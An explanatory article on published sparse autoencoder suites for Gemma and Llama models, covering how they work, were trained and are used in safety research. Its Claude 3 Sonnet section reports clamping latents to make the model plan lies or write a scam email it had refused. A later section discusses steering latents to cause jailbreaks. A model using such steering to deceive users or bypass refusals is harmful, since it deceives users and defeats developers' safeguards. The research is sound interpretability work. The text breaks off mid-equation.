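# Released sparse autoencoder suites for Gemma and Llama models and their use in safety research

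## What a sparse autoencoder is and why laboratories release them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple two-layer neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active units, many of which people can interpret. Researchers have applied SAEs to language models since about 2023, mostly within mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training an SAE for every layer of a modern language model takes a lot of computing power, so a few groups that have enough of it have published their SAEs in suites for others to use. Google DeepMind did so for its Gemma models, and Fudan University's OpenMOSS team and the company Goodfire did so for Meta's Llama models. Gemma and Llama are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters, run them, and attach the published SAEs.

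### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates, and it uses the final list to predict the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called its activations.

Gemma and Llama are transformers, like nearly all current language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's numbers separately. Both parts read from one running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and add their output back to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), the paper behind Google DeepMind's first suite, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones.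 One attention part or MLP usually contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so a fairly large error in copying that contribution does little harm to the model's predictions, while a large error in copying the stream itself does a lot.

### More concepts than dimensions

Most neurons, the units of a network that each output one number, don't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron become active learns very little about what the model is processing. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

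The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction if the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because one active concept looks like faint activity of several others. If each concept is rare, interference is low because few concepts are active at once.

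*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks given five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

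An even smaller example shows why rarity helps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes two independent features, each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), and stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Reading +1 as f₁ and −1 as f₂ fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². At p = 1%, that is one input in ten thousand, and this method recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The method is nonlinear because it treats positive and negative values separately. The best linear reading of h recovers only half the variance, however rare the features are. Any tool for unpacking superposition therefore needs a nonlinear step, such as the one in an SAE.

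It is less certain how far this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that two concepts can lie at right angles to each other but be rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, although the concepts do not overlap and no information is lost. An SAE searches for directions rather than neurons, so it could be useful with or without superposition.

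### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a list of strengths:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder turns the strengths back into an activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation for one token at one place in the model, a list of n numbers. The matrix W_enc has M rows, with M usually far larger than n, so the encoder computes M scores, called pre-activations. The function σ then sets most of them to zero, and its M outputs are the strengths. Each of the M columns of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, then adds the results and the constant b_dec to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training moves x̂ closer to x while limiting the number of nonzero strengths.

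A latent is one of the M units, together with its activation strength and direction. The number of latents, M, is the width of the SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description.

Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. They infer afterwards what a latent might stand for by reading the text on which it is active. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the public announcement of the suite, shows a latent that is active on "socks" in "knock their socks off" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and that apparently stands for idioms. Because that label is a guess from examples, Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the concept it may stand for. Older papers use "feature" for both.

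Shi and colleagues ran a control experiment on SAEs whose directions stayed frozen at, or close to, their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, in which a language model describes what activates a latent and the description is scored by how well it predicts the latent's activity. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. A convincing description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that training has found a concept used by the model being studied.

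### Which latents count as active

Much depends on σ. The earliest SAEs for language models used ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The difficulty, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain, is that the score for an absent concept is low but not always negative, so ReLU lets false positives through. Their remedy is JumpReLU, which keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero:

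JumpReLU_θ(z) = z · H(z − θ)

H is a step function, 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Training adjusts a separate threshold for each latent. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead uses TopK, which keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero.

A toy example makes the difference visible. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and an SAE has three latents with these directions:

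- A: (1, 0)
- B: (0, 1)
- C: (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the encoder is the transpose of the decoder and both biases are zero, so each latent's pre-activation is the dot product of the activation with that latent's direction. The activation (1.2, 1.6) is exactly twice C's direction, so the correct encoding is C at strength 2 and nothing else. The pre-activations are 1.2 for A, 1.6 for B and 0.72 + 1.28 = 2.0 for C. Those for A and B are positive only because their directions overlap with C's.

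| Rule | Strengths of A, B, C | Active latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | 3 | (2.4, 3.2) |
| ReLU with an encoder bias of −1.6 | 0, 0, 0.4 | 1 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 1.8 | 0, 0, 2.0 | 1 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| TopK with K = 1 | 0, 0, 2.0 | 1 | (1.2, 1.6) |

Plain ReLU activates all three latents and produces a reconstruction twice as large as it should be. Lowering the bias removes the false positives but also shrinks the true activation to a fifth of its size. JumpReLU and TopK avoid this because they determine whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is.

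TopK and JumpReLU still make mistakes. If the same SAE receives the activation (2, 2), which is A and B each at strength 2, C scores 2.8, more than either of them. TopK with K = 1 would then keep only C, which isn't present, while JumpReLU with the same threshold would keep all three. The problem should be milder in a real SAE, though it may not disappear, because training adjusts the encoder independently of the decoder and directions in thousands of dimensions can overlap much less than these do.

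The choice between the two rules is partly a matter of convenience. TopK fixes L0 in advance and gives every token the same number of latents, while JumpReLU lets a complicated token have more latents than a simple one. On Gemma 2 9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0, and often slightly better.

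### What safety researchers want to read and change

Researchers were reading and altering models' activations before SAEs were introduced. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Much of the work with SAEs concerns refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, usually because its developers trained it not to help with harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

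Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance or collect examples of it. This makes SAEs attractive for safety work, since the worrying concept may be one that nobody thought to label.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic's previous SAEs had been trained on activations from a one-layer model. The new ones, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, were trained on activations from the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

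Many latents matched things that safety researchers worry about. One fired on text about treacherous turns, in which someone gains trust and then betrays it. Another fired on text about people biding their time and hiding their strength. Others matched secrecy, manipulation, flattery, gender bias in professions, racist slurs and biological weapons. The team then steered Sonnet by clamping latents, which means fixing a latent's strength at a multiple of the highest value they had observed. With the secrecy latent at five times its maximum, Sonnet's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. With a latent for scam emails at ten times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a fraudulent request for money that it had previously refused to write. Anthropic said in its public summary that people use jailbreaks to try to exploit the same hidden ability to produce harmful text.

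Steering could also make the model more honest. When asked to forget a word, Sonnet said it had done so, which a transformer cannot do. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers clamped it at twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Templeton and colleagues write that they might not have predicted this latent beforehand, which illustrates the point about unlabelled concepts.

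Templeton and colleagues stress that these demonstrations on selected prompts do not show any latent to be useful for safety. A latent that fires on lies may reflect knowledge about lying rather than lying itself. They also compared their latents with directions computed from the same few examples they had used to find the latents, by subtracting activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. Most of these directions failed to steer the model, but such methods are hard to use with so few examples, and the team did not conclude that they fail in general.

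Outside researchers could not build on this work, because an SAE works only on the activations of the model it was trained on, and nobody outside Anthropic could read Sonnet's. Anthropic also did not disclose the model's size, and it left the units off some plots. Outside researchers had much the same problem with OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, which had 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues put its latents online for people to browse, but the SAEs they released for others to run were for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

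### Why others did not simply train their own

Some academic groups trained SAEs on open-weight models instead, but mostly on small models or at a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to the resources that training SAEs takes, which are far greater than for probes or steering directions. The widest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Its two matrices hold about 134 million weights, whereas a linear probe on the same layer needs 512 weights and a constant. Each SAE covers only one place in one layer, and training it also requires running the language model over billions of tokens to collect activations.

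Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of active latents, a larger language model needs a wider SAE to reach the same reconstruction error. Some of that width may be wasted. In the 34-million-latent SAE for Sonnet, about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Sonnet, and that finding them all, in all layers, would take much more computing power than training the model had. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that fully mapping a frontier model may take billions or trillions of latents. When OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

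Training SAEs on only one layer saves money but misses much of the model's computation. On some prompts, Templeton and colleagues found no interesting intermediate steps in Sonnet's middle layer, and they suspected that the relevant computation happened earlier or later. Following a behaviour through a model requires SAEs at many layers, and Google DeepMind used more than a fifth of the computing power needed to train GPT-3 to train them for Gemma 2.

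Once an SAE has been trained, though, using it takes little effort. Templeton and colleagues describe training as a one-time expense that yields millions of latents, after which one or a few well-chosen prompts are typically enough to find a relevant one. This is a good argument for sharing, since other researchers can search the latents without training their own SAE. The value of sharing depends on whether the latents work better than methods that need less compute, and the evidence so far is mixed at best. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues review, classifiers built on SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary probes in each of four conditions (scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data), though they did better on some individual datasets.

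Google DeepMind paid for its suite because it wanted Gemma 2 to become "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". It hoped that outside researchers would take on problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks, which it believed arise only in larger models. Lieberum and colleagues also acknowledged that SAEs were still an immature technique. They listed open problems that included how to measure an SAE's performance and whether the approach would survive determined attempts to break it, and they wanted people outside industry to work on both.

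## Choosing a released suite for Gemma or Llama

An SAE is useful only for the model, layer and site it was trained on, so choosing a suite mostly means choosing a model. The site is the part of the layer whose activations the SAE reconstructs, which can be the attention output, the MLP output, or the residual stream after both. Several suites also include transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input.

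The table lists the main suites for Gemma and Llama up to the end of 2025. A base model has learned only to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions. Widths are rounded powers of two. Developers write 2¹⁷ as 128k or 131k, and 2¹⁸ as 256k or 262k; the table uses the larger figure. A dash means the release's own description gives no figure.

| Suite | Model | Base or chat | Layers | Sites | Widths | L0 | Licence |
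|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | Base | All 26 | Attention, MLP, residual; transcoders | 16k, 65k; up to 1M at a few layers | Several versions | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | Base | All 42 | Attention, MLP, residual | 16k, 131k; up to 1M at a few layers | Several versions | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | Chat | 9, 20, 31 | Residual | 16k, 131k | Several versions | CC-BY-4.0 |
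| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | Base | 10, 22, 34 | Residual | 131k | Several versions | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | All 32 | Attention, MLP, residual; transcoders | 32k, 131k | 50 | Apache 2.0 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 19 | Residual | – | 91 | Llama 3.1 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | Chat | 50 | Residual | – | 121 | Llama 3.3 |
| Llama Scope R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | Probably all 32 | Residual | 32k | – | Apache 2.0 |
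| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Both | All | Attention, MLP, residual; transcoders | 16k, 262k | 10, 100 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | The same five sizes | Both | Four per model | Attention, MLP, residual; transcoders | 16k, 65k, 262k; 1M for residual only | 10, 50, 150 | CC-BY-4.0 |

### What the suites contain

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in it, nearly all for two base models. Three sites per layer, at two widths each, give 156 SAEs for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 252 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Most come in several versions with different L0s, for a total of more than 2,000. For one middle layer of each of these models, the suite includes SAEs at every power-of-two width from 16k to 1M, so researchers can study how latents change as an SAE gets wider. The suite covers only three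 layers each of the 27B model and the 9B chat model.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It includes dictionaries in two widths for four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, making 256 in total, of which 64 are transcoders. Users have fewer choices to make than with Gemma Scope because the only L0 available is about 50.

The same team, OpenMOSS, later trained SAEs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further to reason at length before answering. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, dates this suite, Llama Scope R1, to February 2025. It has three versions, trained on general text, mathematical reasoning, or equal amounts of both. The download page, OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, has almost no description (31 bytes), so users have to work out most of this from the folder names. The files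 take up 103 gigabytes, almost exactly what 96 SAEs of this size would need at four bytes per weight, which suggests that each version has one SAE for each of 32 layers.

Goodfire's two SAEs cover one layer each, but both are for chat models, one of which has 70 billion parameters. The company published them on January 10, 2025, with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. It trained both on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots. Goodfire's earlier *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, in experiments with Llama 3 8B, SAEs trained on a base model or on web text transferred less well to chat. Goodfire suspected that many influential latents fire on the special tokens that structure a conversation, which ordinary text doesn't contain.

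Gemma Scope 2, released on December 19, 2025, is the only suite in the table that covers every layer of a chat model, and it does so for five sizes of Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the public announcement, reports a total of more than a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. The technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), also describes dictionaries that span several layers, with crosscoders for all five sizes and cross-layer transcoders for the 270M and 1B models.

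Licences rarely determine which suite to choose. CC-BY-4.0 and Apache 2.0 both let people reuse and modify the files, including commercially, if they give credit or keep the notices. Goodfire releases its SAEs under Meta's Llama licences. A permissive SAE licence doesn't change the terms of the underlying model, and Lieberum and colleagues point out that Gemma 2 has a separate licence written by Google.

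### Releases from 2026

Much of the work on Gemma 4 has come from individuals. In June 2026, David Chanin, a developer of the SAELens software library, published *Gemma 4 SAEs*, which covers selected layers of three base models. For example, the SAE at layer 17 of the small E2B model has 65k latents, and the one at layer 30 of the 31B model has 131k. The SAEs for the middle-sized E4B model did not work on the chat version, and Tawfeek (2026), in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it*, published versions trained further on chat activations. Tawfeek notes that Chanin's repository declares no licence, so its terms of reuse are unclear.

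Two other releases each cover every layer of one model. *gemma-loupe* has 49,152 latents for each of the 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B and includes the text that activates each latent most strongly. *60 Layers of Interpretability* (Kruger) has 43,008 latents for each of the 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B. It includes labels by Claude and GPT-4o for 50 latents per layer, or 3,000 out of about 2.6 million, so anyone who wants to search the rest has to label them first.

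Small releases like these leave more of the checking to the user. Tawfeek acknowledges that each SAE comes from a single training run, that the latents have no descriptions yet, and that nobody has measured how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstructions replace its true activations.

Researchers have also used the older suites as starting points for new SAEs. In *ProbeSAE*, Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026) further trained SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on labelled examples of toxicity and sentiment. This approach suits someone who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it.

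Outside these two families, the closest equivalent is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. It has 14 groups of SAEs for seven models, with widths from 32k to 128k and 50 or 100 active latents per token. It covers every layer of each model, but only the residual stream. Six of the models are base models. The seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is a 64-layer chat model about as large as the largest Gemma 3. *Qwen-Scope* also has SAEs for two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. None of the Gemma and Llama suites in the table covers such a model.

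### Behaviours or circuits

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that made the suite, recommends residual-stream SAEs for finding latents connected to a behaviour. A concept can appear in the residual stream regardless of which earlier layer computed it. An SAE on one MLP's output covers only what that MLP adds, which is useful once a researcher has reason to suspect that MLP.

The post recommends transcoders on every layer for studying circuits, the chains of steps that lead from a model's input to its output. A residual-stream SAE can show that a concept is absent before an MLP and present after it, but not how the MLP produced it. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sparse approximation of its computation. McDougall and colleagues explain that if attention patterns are held fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another becomes linear, which makes it much easier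 to trace. The team recommends the transcoders that have an additional linear connection from input to output, because they reconstructed the MLP better.

### How wide and how sparse

For behaviours, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests a width of 262k and an L0 of 30 to 60. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the 4B chat model recommends a width of 64k or 256k and a medium L0. Neither gives measurements to support its advice, so the advice is best read as based on experience of examining many latents.

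Wider SAEs can make finer distinctions. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found a latent in their 131k SAE that fired only on Brexit. The closest latent in the 32k SAE responded to historical movements in general. In safety work, a narrow SAE might have one latent for crime while a wide one has separate latents for fraud and burglary. A researcher who wants to detect fraud would then prefer the wide one.

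Wider SAEs need more memory. The activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, so a 16k SAE for it has about 75 million weights. A 262k SAE would have 1.2 billion, and the 1M SAEs have about 4.8 billion, nearly twice as many as the model. One wide SAE is manageable on a good graphics card, but circuit work requires a transcoder at every layer. For all 26 layers, that means about 2 billion weights at 16k or 31 billion at 262k. This is why the Gemma Scope 2 team suggests 16k for circuit work, particularly on the larger models, even though wider transcoders allow a richer analysis.

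A width of 16k is also enough for learning the tools or taking a first look at a broad concept. Lieberum and colleagues note on the Gemma Scope landing page that Neuronpedia's original demo of the suite uses an SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 71.

Narrow SAEs may also be better for steering. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) report in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that SAEs narrower and sparser than usual worked better for steering, especially around the middle of the model. They expect classifiers to do better with wide SAEs from early or late layers, depending on the task. The Gemma Scope 2 team, however, recommends 262k for steering as well. McGrath and colleagues were speaking from experience and published no comparison, so someone who plans to steer Gemma 3 should probably try both 16k and 262k.

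A medium L0 is a compromise between accurate reconstruction and the number of activations a person has to read. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that raising L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on how well a language model could describe the latents. The main drawback of a higher L0 is the extra reading. On a 200-token prompt, an SAE with an L0 of 50 produces 10,000 activations at a single layer, and one with an L0 of 150 produces 30,000.

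This advice can't be followed at every layer, because Gemma Scope 2 offers medium L0s only at four layers per model, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. For Gemma 3 27B these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Every other layer has only SAEs with target L0s of 10 and 100. A researcher who finds a promising latent in a medium-L0 SAE at layer 31 and wants to follow it into layer 32 therefore has to switch to a sparser or denser SAE, which may divide up the same concept differently.

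### One layer of a large model or every layer of a small one

The choice is harder for Llama than for Gemma, because Goodfire's suite covers one layer of a 70B chat model, while Llama Scope covers every layer of an 8B base model.

The argument for the 70B model is that some behaviours appear only in larger models. A small model may not be able to carry out a deception that takes several steps, which would leave nothing for an SAE to find. But the 70B model needs much more memory. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 140 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the 8B model.

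An SAE for a single layer, in this case about five eighths of the way through the model, misses the computation before and after that layer. It can also limit steering. Goodfire found that some latents in its earlier SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3 8B reliably changed the model's behaviour, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. It conjectured that the model writes some concepts into the residual stream over several layers, so a change at layer 19 would alter only part of such a concept and later layers would add the rest.

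The 8B suite is therefore better for studying how a behaviour arises, and the 70B SAE is better for testing whether a capable chat model represents something at all. Llama Scope has a drawback for safety work, because its SAEs were trained on the base model and refusal is mostly a behaviour of chat models. The SAEs may still work on the chat version, but a researcher has to check.

Gemma Scope 2 has made the choice of suite less important. It covers every layer of the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, a model large enough to show many of the behaviours that interest safety researchers. Gemma Scope 2 is probably the best place to start for a new project on refusal or jailbreaks, unless the project is specifically about Llama or aims to reproduce a result from an older suite.

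### Loading an SAE with SAELens

SAELens is a free Python library for training, loading and analysing SAEs. Loading one takes two names: the release, and the SAE within it.

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical",
                          "layer_12/width_16k/canonical")

strengths = sae.encode(activations)   # 16,384 numbers per token
rebuilt = sae.decode(strengths)       # 2,304 numbers per token
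```

In the first name, "pt" (pretrained) marks the base model and "res" the residual stream. Google uses "it" (instruction-tuned) for chat models. "Canonical" replaces the L0 value, so the user doesn't have to choose a sparsity version. To get the activations, the user has to run Gemma 2 2B separately with any tool that can record them.

SAELens accepts any activations of the right length, so some mistakes cause no error message. The residual stream has 2,304 numbers at every layer of both Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, so the base model's layer-12 SAE will also run on activations from layer 20 or from the chat model. The list of active latents it returns may then be meaningless.

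The folder names and L0 labels in Gemma Scope 2 are easy to misread. In the repository for the 4B chat model, `resid_post` holds the full range of widths and L0s for layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, while `resid_post_all` holds a smaller range for every layer. The sample code on Google's model card tries to load layer 12 from `resid_post`, which doesn't contain it. The L0 labels are approximate. The model card gives "large" as 60 to 150, while the announcement post gives the top range as 90 to 150. Each SAE's `config.json` file has the exact L0.

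SAELens can also load any SAE trained with it and uploaded to Hugging Face. A downloaded SAE could have been tampered with, so its origin matters.

### What Neuronpedia displays

Researchers can answer many questions without writing code by using Neuronpedia, which has a page for each latent in the suites it hosts. Neuronpedia announced pages for more than 64 million latents from Gemma Scope 2 alone.

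A latent's page shows the passages that activate it most strongly, how often it is active, and the output tokens it makes more likely. It also lists latents with similar directions. Visitors can search for latents by description, or enter a sentence and see which latents activate on it. For many models, they can also steer with a latent in the browser. Some releases have fewer functions. Chanin's SAE for Gemma 4 31B, for example, has pages to browse but did not accept new text when it went online. For Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia's demo starts from safety-relevant latents in the 27B chat model.

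The descriptions on these pages need checking. Latent 867 at layer 15 of Llama Scope R1 has the label "mathematical expressions or calculations involving variables and constants". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the label, and Neuronpedia displays no score for how well it predicts the latent's activity. The page's examples come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about three million tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would have about three examples there, too few to be confident about what it stands for.

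Hosted services can also be discontinued. Goodfire first offered its SAEs through an API that let outsiders search for latents and steer Llama without running the model themselves. In February 2026, Goodfire posted a notice on its site that it had deprecated the API and its demo. The model cards for both SAEs still direct users to the API for labels. People who had downloaded the SAEs could keep using them, and Neuronpedia lists the 70B one, but work that depended on the API had to move elsewhere.

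### Whether to release harmful latents

A latent that helps a researcher detect criminal content can also help someone make a model produce it. Goodfire, describing its work with Haize Labs, a company that tests models for weaknesses, acknowledged that steering towards or away from particular latents can cause jailbreaks.

Goodfire removed the latents it considered harmful from its Llama SAEs before release. The model cards *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* and *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* say that safety researchers can ask for access to the removed latents. McGrath and colleagues report that Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model. These figures include dead latents, which never fire, so they don't show how many harmful ones there were or whether the smaller model had more. Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of crimes,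 which the team traced to the conversations in the training data.

In December 2024, McGrath and colleagues did not believe that publishing SAEs for the leading open models made a meaningful difference to larger dangers, such as biological risks or persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. They promised to develop safety evaluations as their work grew. Their argument depends on the models' capabilities, so it would need to be made again for a stronger model.

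Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 mentions no such filtering, and it illustrates the suite with a latent for online scams and fraudulent emails. Releasing a suite unfiltered seems reasonable when the model's weights are already public. Removing latents probably does little to stop a determined attacker, because anyone who can run Llama can compute a steering direction from a handful of examples, or fine-tune the model to stop refusing, without an SAE.

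Goodfire's public SAEs are incomplete, which hinders safety research. Someone who searches them for latents about violent crime may find few or none, even if Llama represents the subject in detail. Before concluding anything from such a gap, a researcher would need to ask Goodfire for the complete version or repeat the search in another suite.

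## How the suites were trained across layers

An SAE's training explains a good deal about its behavior, including why the strengths of latents from different layers are not comparable and why the newest suite lacks latents that fire on a large share of all tokens. The procedure is much the same at every layer. The developers run text through the language model, collect the activations at one site, shuffle and rescale them, and train the SAE to reconstruct them. They then fold the rescaling into the SAE's weights so that the SAE works on the model's ordinary activations.

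### Collecting activations

Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) ran Gemma 2 on the kind of text that Google had used to train the first Gemma models, which was mostly English. Llama Scope (He et al.) used SlimPajama, a public collection that includes web pages, code, books and scientific papers, and cut every document off at 1,024 tokens. Both trained their SAEs without the special tokens that mark the start and end of a document, so users should normally ignore what an SAE returns for those tokens.

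Users also have to record activations at exactly the same point as the developers. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs take the outputs of all of a layer's parallel attention heads, joined into one list, before a final matrix mixes them. Its MLP SAEs take the MLP's output after the normalisation step that follows it. Layer numbers start at 0, so the SAE for layer 20 belongs to the twenty-first layer.

Activations take up far more space than text. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers per token, and Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in four bytes. For 8 billion tokens at one site, that makes:

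8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about 104 tebibytes (TiB), which the team rounds to 100. A tebibyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, and a pebibyte (PiB) is 1,024 tebibytes. The table extends the calculation to the whole suite, assuming for simplicity that the activations at all three sites in a layer have the same length.

| Activations | TiB per site | Sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, every layer | 104 | 126 | 12.8 PiB |
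| Gemma 2 2B, every layer | 67 | 78 | 5.1 PiB |
| Another 8 billion tokens for the widest SAEs | 67 or 104 | 6 | 0.5 PiB |
| Gemma 2 27B, three layers | 134 | 3 | 0.4 PiB |
| Gemma 2 9B chat, three layers | 104 | 3 | 0.3 PiB |

The total is about 19 PiB. The team reports saving about 20 PiB, which includes a reserve of extra tokens. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues compare this to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

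The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than running the language model once more to regenerate them. All the SAEs at a site can learn from the same stored activations. Storing them also let the researchers retrain an SAE whenever they wanted to try a new setting.

The main difficulty was reading the data quickly enough. An SAE has only two layers, so each training step is short, and a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B needs more than a gibibyte of activations per second. The team therefore used servers that each read part of the data for one site and supplied it to several training jobs at once. If one job fell behind, the servers could reread the data to supply the batches it had missed.

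OpenMOSS did not have that much storage, so it generated activations as needed. Each graphics card held a copy of Llama, which filled a buffer with activations. The SAE trained on these in random order until it had used half the buffer, and then Llama refilled it. He et al. report that one Nvidia A100 card is enough to train an SAE for an 8B model this way, so a university group could use the method. The drawback is that Llama Scope has SAEs of two widths at each site, and training them separately means generating the same activations twice.

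### Shuffling, rescaling and training

Activations from the same document resemble one another, so a batch of neighbouring tokens would give the SAE a narrow sample of what the model represents. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in groups of about a million. They suspected that perfectly shuffling the whole dataset would make little difference, but did not test this.

Next, the team divided the activations from each site by a constant chosen so that their average squared length became 1. The length of the raw activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Without rescaling, a sparsity setting that worked at one layer could be much too strong or too weak at another, and the team would have had to tune the setting separately for hundreds of sites.

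The SAEs with 16k latents trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 1M latents on 16 billion, and all the others on 8 billion. Each training step used 4,096 activations, so 8 billion tokens took nearly two million steps. For an SAE with 131k latents, each step took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so the whole run would have taken about a day.

Training a single SAE takes little compute compared with training a large language model. An SAE with 131k latents for Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million weights, and training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training on 8 billion tokens therefore takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about one seven-thousandth of the 3.1 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. Training all of Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute because the suite contains more than 2,000 SAEs.

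According to the announcement by Lieberum and colleagues, training Gemma Scope took about 15% of the computing power that Google used to train Gemma 2 9B. The total for Gemma 2 9B excludes the computing power used to run the larger model whose predictions it learned to imitate.

McDougall and colleagues stored 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, about five times what the first suite required. Gemma Scope 2 has a trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in the first suite.

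### Folding the scale back into the weights

During training, the SAE works on rescaled activations and also subtracts the decoder's constant, b_dec, before encoding. For a raw activation x_raw, the strengths are:

f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc(x_raw / C − b_dec) + b_enc)

It would be easy for users to forget these extra steps. Lieberum and colleagues removed the need for them by replacing three sets of values after training:

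b_enc′ = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

b_dec′ = C b_dec

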